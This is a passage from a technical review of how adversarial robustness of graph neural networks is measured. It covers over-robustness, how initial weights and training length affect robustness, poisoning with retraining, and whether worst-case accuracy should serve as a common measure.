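These distances don't measure whether the correct label has changed along with the graph. We can calculate this for the synthetic graphs of Gosch and colleagues, where links within a class are 4.2 times as likely as links between classes. Each neighbour from class A therefore multiplies the odds that a node belongs to A by about 4.2, and each neighbour from class B divides them by the same number. If a node has uninformative features, three neighbours from A and one from B, the odds are about 18 to 1 in favour of A. Adding two links to B makes the odds even. Adding a third makes B about four times as likely as A, so a model that still predicts A is probably wrong, although its prediction is perfectly stable.

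Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness. To find out how often common budgets allow it, they linked test nodes to nodes of the other class and counted how often the most likely class changed.

| $K$ (distance between the classes' features) | One added edge | Three added edges | The node's degree plus two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.3% | 58.5% | 100% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 46.8% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 28.8% | 80.5% |
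| 4 | 0.8% | 5.1% | 24.8% |

The budget in the last column is close to the one used in the original tests of Nettack. With moderately informative features ($K=1$), perturbations within that budget can change the correct answer for nearly every node. The percentages fall as $K$ rises because the features start to outweigh the edges. At $K=4$, a typical node's own features provide as much evidence as five or six neighbours.

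They then measured what share of real models' robustness was over-robustness. They counted how many changed edges each prediction withstood, divided by the node's degree, and averaged the results. If a node with four neighbours keeps its predicted label through four changes but its correct label changes at the third, half of its measured robustness is over-robustness. With each node's budget equal to its degree and $K=0.5$, the share for a GCN was 30.3% under a weak attack that added links to similar-looking nodes, and 11.4% under Nettack, which usually breaks the prediction sooner. Applying label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges, to the GCN's predictions reduced the 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering accuracy.

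Taking over-robustness into account didn't change the ranking of models under strong attacks, but it could change the ranking considerably under weak ones. This is another reason to prefer strong attacks, and it suggests keeping budgets well below a node's degree.

It is harder to tell how far this applies to real graphs, where nobody knows the process that produced the labels. On Cora-ML, the median document with a single link kept its GCN prediction until it had gained more than ten links to another class. Gosch and colleagues conjecture that the most stable predictions on this graph are over-robust. But adding false citations to a paper on genetics doesn't turn it into a paper on physics. The Bayes-optimal classifier treats every edge as genuine, so it gives the wrong answer when the edges are forged. Similarly, a fraudster who adds ten fake friends is still a fraudster, but when a criminal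 takes over an honest account, its new links are real evidence and the prediction should change. Gosch and colleagues have this second case in mind when they recommend label propagation as a defence. The two events can produce the same graph, so no measure computed from the graph alone can determine which prediction is right.

They also prove that robustness need not reduce accuracy if we count only changes that preserve the most likely class. This follows almost directly from the definition, which uses the most accurate possible classifier to decide whether the class has changed. The result is still useful because it corrects the idea that a trade-off is unavoidable.

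Later research has tried several ways to define a graph's meaning. *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) avoids the difficulty by testing models that count small patterns, such as cycles of four nodes, since a computer can recount them after every change. Even then, researchers must choose whether to preserve the count or the particular cycles, because a change that destroys one cycle and creates another preserves only the count. *AHSG* (2024) argues that neither a budget nor a constraint such as keeping the degree distribution reliably preserves a graph's meaning. It instead limits how far an attack may move the graph's internal representation in a neural network. This could work for designing attacks, but as a definition of meaning it depends on the network that produces the representation.

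A more promising approach is to state an assumption about the labels. To prove generalisation bounds, *Graph Representational Learning* (2025) assumes that the true probability of each class differs between two graphs by at most $C$ times their distance, measured by a generalised TMD. If the most likely class leads the next by $g$, it stays the most likely under any perturbation smaller than $g/(2C)$, so a budget below this limit would preserve the correct answer. This approach still requires an estimate of $C$ for the application, and the assumption fails if TMD is zero for two graphs with different labels.

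### Initial weights and training length

Two models with the same architecture and data can also differ in robustness because of their initial weights and how long they were trained. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues, 2025) studies this for GCNs, GINs and ordinary neural networks.

Their argument tracks the distance between a layer's weights and the optimum $W_*$ towards which training moves. The gradient is zero at the optimum and is assumed to change at a limited rate $\kappa$. A training step with learning rate $\eta\le1/\kappa$ can therefore multiply the distance by at most $1+\eta\kappa$, which is no more than 2. After $t$ steps from initial weights $W_0$,

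$$\|W_t\|\le 2^t\|W_0\|+2^{t+1}\|W_*\|.$$

Ennadir and colleagues replace each weight norm in the bounds of Abbahaddou and colleagues with this limit. The new bounds grow with the size of the initial weights and the number of training epochs. Starting with all weights at zero would minimize the bounds, but such a model usually learns badly.

The bound is far too large to be of practical use. After 200 epochs, the factor $2^t$ is about $10^{60}$ for each layer. The sharper factor $(1+\eta\kappa)^t$ is 7.3 if $\eta\kappa=0.01$, but measuring $\|W_t\|$ after training gives a better bound than either. The theory also doesn't prove that long training makes a model fragile. If the weights converge to $W_*$, as the paper assumes, their norms level off while the bound keeps doubling. For strongly convex losses, the paper proves a bound in which the influence of the initial weights fades with training,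 but the losses of GNNs are not generally convex.

The experiments are more convincing. Ennadir and colleagues trained two-layer GCNs on Cora and CiteSeer, repeated each test ten times, and attacked the models with PGD and Mettack at budgets of 10% to 40% of the edges. As training continued, accuracy on the unaltered graph rose and then levelled off, while accuracy under attack peaked and then began to fall. Drawing initial weights from a wider Gaussian made the attacks more successful, by 5 to 15 points at the larger budgets. Larger uniform and orthogonal initial weights had the same effect. With GINs on Cora, several standard initialisations gave similar accuracy without an attack, but the differences between them grew with the budget. The largest gap, about 60 points, came from an ordinary neural network that classified images of digits, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in GNNs.

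A result for "the GCN on Cora" is a result for one training recipe. We can account for this by training several models from different random starts with the same stopping rule and reporting the spread. If two architectures' scores under attack differ by 5 points, and changing the initial weights of either one changes its score by 10, the comparison doesn't show which architecture is more robust.

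### Retraining on a poisoned graph

Poisoning adds a further change that no bound for a fixed model covers. Let $\theta$ be the weights trained on the original graph $G$ and $\hat\theta$ those trained on the altered graph $\hat G$. The triangle inequality separates the two effects:

$$\|f_\theta(G)-f_{\hat\theta}(\hat G)\|\le\underbrace{\|f_\theta(G)-f_\theta(\hat G)\|}_{\text{same weights, altered graph}}+\underbrace{\|f_\theta(\hat G)-f_{\hat\theta}(\hat G)\|}_{\text{altered weights, same graph}}.$$

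A stability bound limits only the part of a prediction's change that occurs with the weights held fixed. To limit the part caused by retraining, we would need to know how far training can move the weights when a few edges change. With a non-convex loss, a small change in the data could lead training to a different optimum. If an attacker alters only edges that are too far from a document for a two-layer GNN to reach, the part covered by the bound is zero, but retraining can still change the prediction for that document.

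As described earlier, certificates based on partitioning and voting avoid the problem but require training many models. Experimenters need to retrain on the unaltered graph as well, which takes less computation. For example, if 4% of labels change between two training runs on the unaltered graph and 6% change after poisoning, the attack may be responsible for only a small part of the 6%. The published procedure of Ngo and colleagues retrains on the poisoned graph but doesn't include this comparison.

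### The case for a common measure

All of these remedies can be built into a single quantity. Let $\Phi_\Delta(G)$ be the set of graphs that an attacker with budget $\Delta$ can produce, and $y_v$ the correct label of node $v$. Worst-case accuracy is the share of nodes that the model classifies correctly on every one of those graphs:

$$a(\Delta)=\frac1n\sum_v\ \min_{\hat G\in\Phi_\Delta(G)}\mathbf 1\big[f(\hat G)_v=y_v\big].$$

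The measure doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, and a constant classifier gets no more than its ordinary accuracy, $a(0)$. The definition doesn't refer to layers, weights or attention, so it applies to both a GAT and a GIN, even though the stability bounds for these two models differ so much in quality. To apply the measure to poisoning, we only need to retrain $f$ on each $\hat G$. The measure is also easy to interpret for someone deciding whether to use the model.

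Nobody can usually compute $a(\Delta)$, but certified accuracy is never above it and attacked accuracy is never below it. Many of the methods in the table can therefore be seen as different ways of narrowing down one number. If model A has a certified accuracy of 62% and model B falls to 58% under some attack within the same budget, then A is more robust at that budget, whatever certificates or attacks we later discover. If the two ranges overlap, the comparison remains open, and researchers know that they need a better certificate or a stronger attack. (The certificate and the attack have to apply to the same model, so an attack on a plain GCN doesn't count against its smoothed version.)

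*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) designed adaptive attacks for graph transformers, whose attention can link nodes that are not neighbours, and compared very different architectures by their accuracy under the strongest attacks. A GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers. Comparing weight norms or Lipschitz bounds could not have shown this, because the designs differ too much.

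A common measure would also make it harder for researchers to pick the one that makes a new method look best. Six measures of the same circuit models gave conflicting results, and a researcher free to choose among them could have called almost any of those models robust. Ngo and colleagues call for a standard protocol for experiments, which would complement a common measure, since the measure is of little use if everyone computes it under different conditions.

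### The case for several measures

The objection to worst-case accuracy is that its budget hides the most important decision, which is how to weigh random errors against attacks. Suppose model A loses 1% of its labels when links go missing at random and 50% under attack, while model B loses 5% and 20%. A chemist with noisy data should choose A, and a bank that expects fraud should choose B. Any single score must weight the two situations, and the right weights depend on the user. The review *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) makes a similar point. Many attacks assume that the attacker can rewrite any edge, which a real adversary may be unable to do, so robustness is a central concern in some applications and mostly theoretical in others. The review also notes that certificates cover only restricted attacks and modest budgets. For large budgets, the gap between certified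 and attacked accuracy may be so wide that the common measure cannot rank models.

Worst-case accuracy also discards information that other measures keep. It counts a prediction that barely survives an attack the same as one whose score doesn't move, and it doesn't explain failures. A stability bound, however loose, shows which weights or degrees could be responsible, and the formula for feature-weighted change led to an attack that plain worst-case analysis had missed. Other measures describe a pair of models rather than a single one. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) proposes a transferability rate, which measures how well graphs altered to attack one GNN work against another. This is relevant when attackers have a surrogate model. The paper combines the rate with a measure of how confidence changes under structured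 perturbations, because neither can replace the other.

Stability is also not always desirable. The prediction for a stolen account ought to change, and a measure that counts only unchanged predictions would penalise a model that correctly changes it. Gosch and colleagues therefore measure robustness and over-robustness separately, then combine them in a harmonic mean. When edges mattered, the best combined result generally came from an MLP with label propagation, which an ordinary comparison of GNNs would not have included.

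The strongest case for using several measures comes from comparisons across datasets. In the exact verification tests, deleting one edge could change the prediction for nearly every molecule in MUTAG, but a partial check found such an edge for few of the documents in Cora. This doesn't show that the MUTAG model is worse, because removing one bond from a small molecule is a much larger change than removing one citation from a network of thousands, and it may produce a molecule with different properties. Worst-case accuracy is the best candidate for ranking models on the same graph under the same allowed changes. Using it to rank models across graphs would require knowing how many citation removals are equivalent to removing one bond, and no distance proposed so far establishes this.
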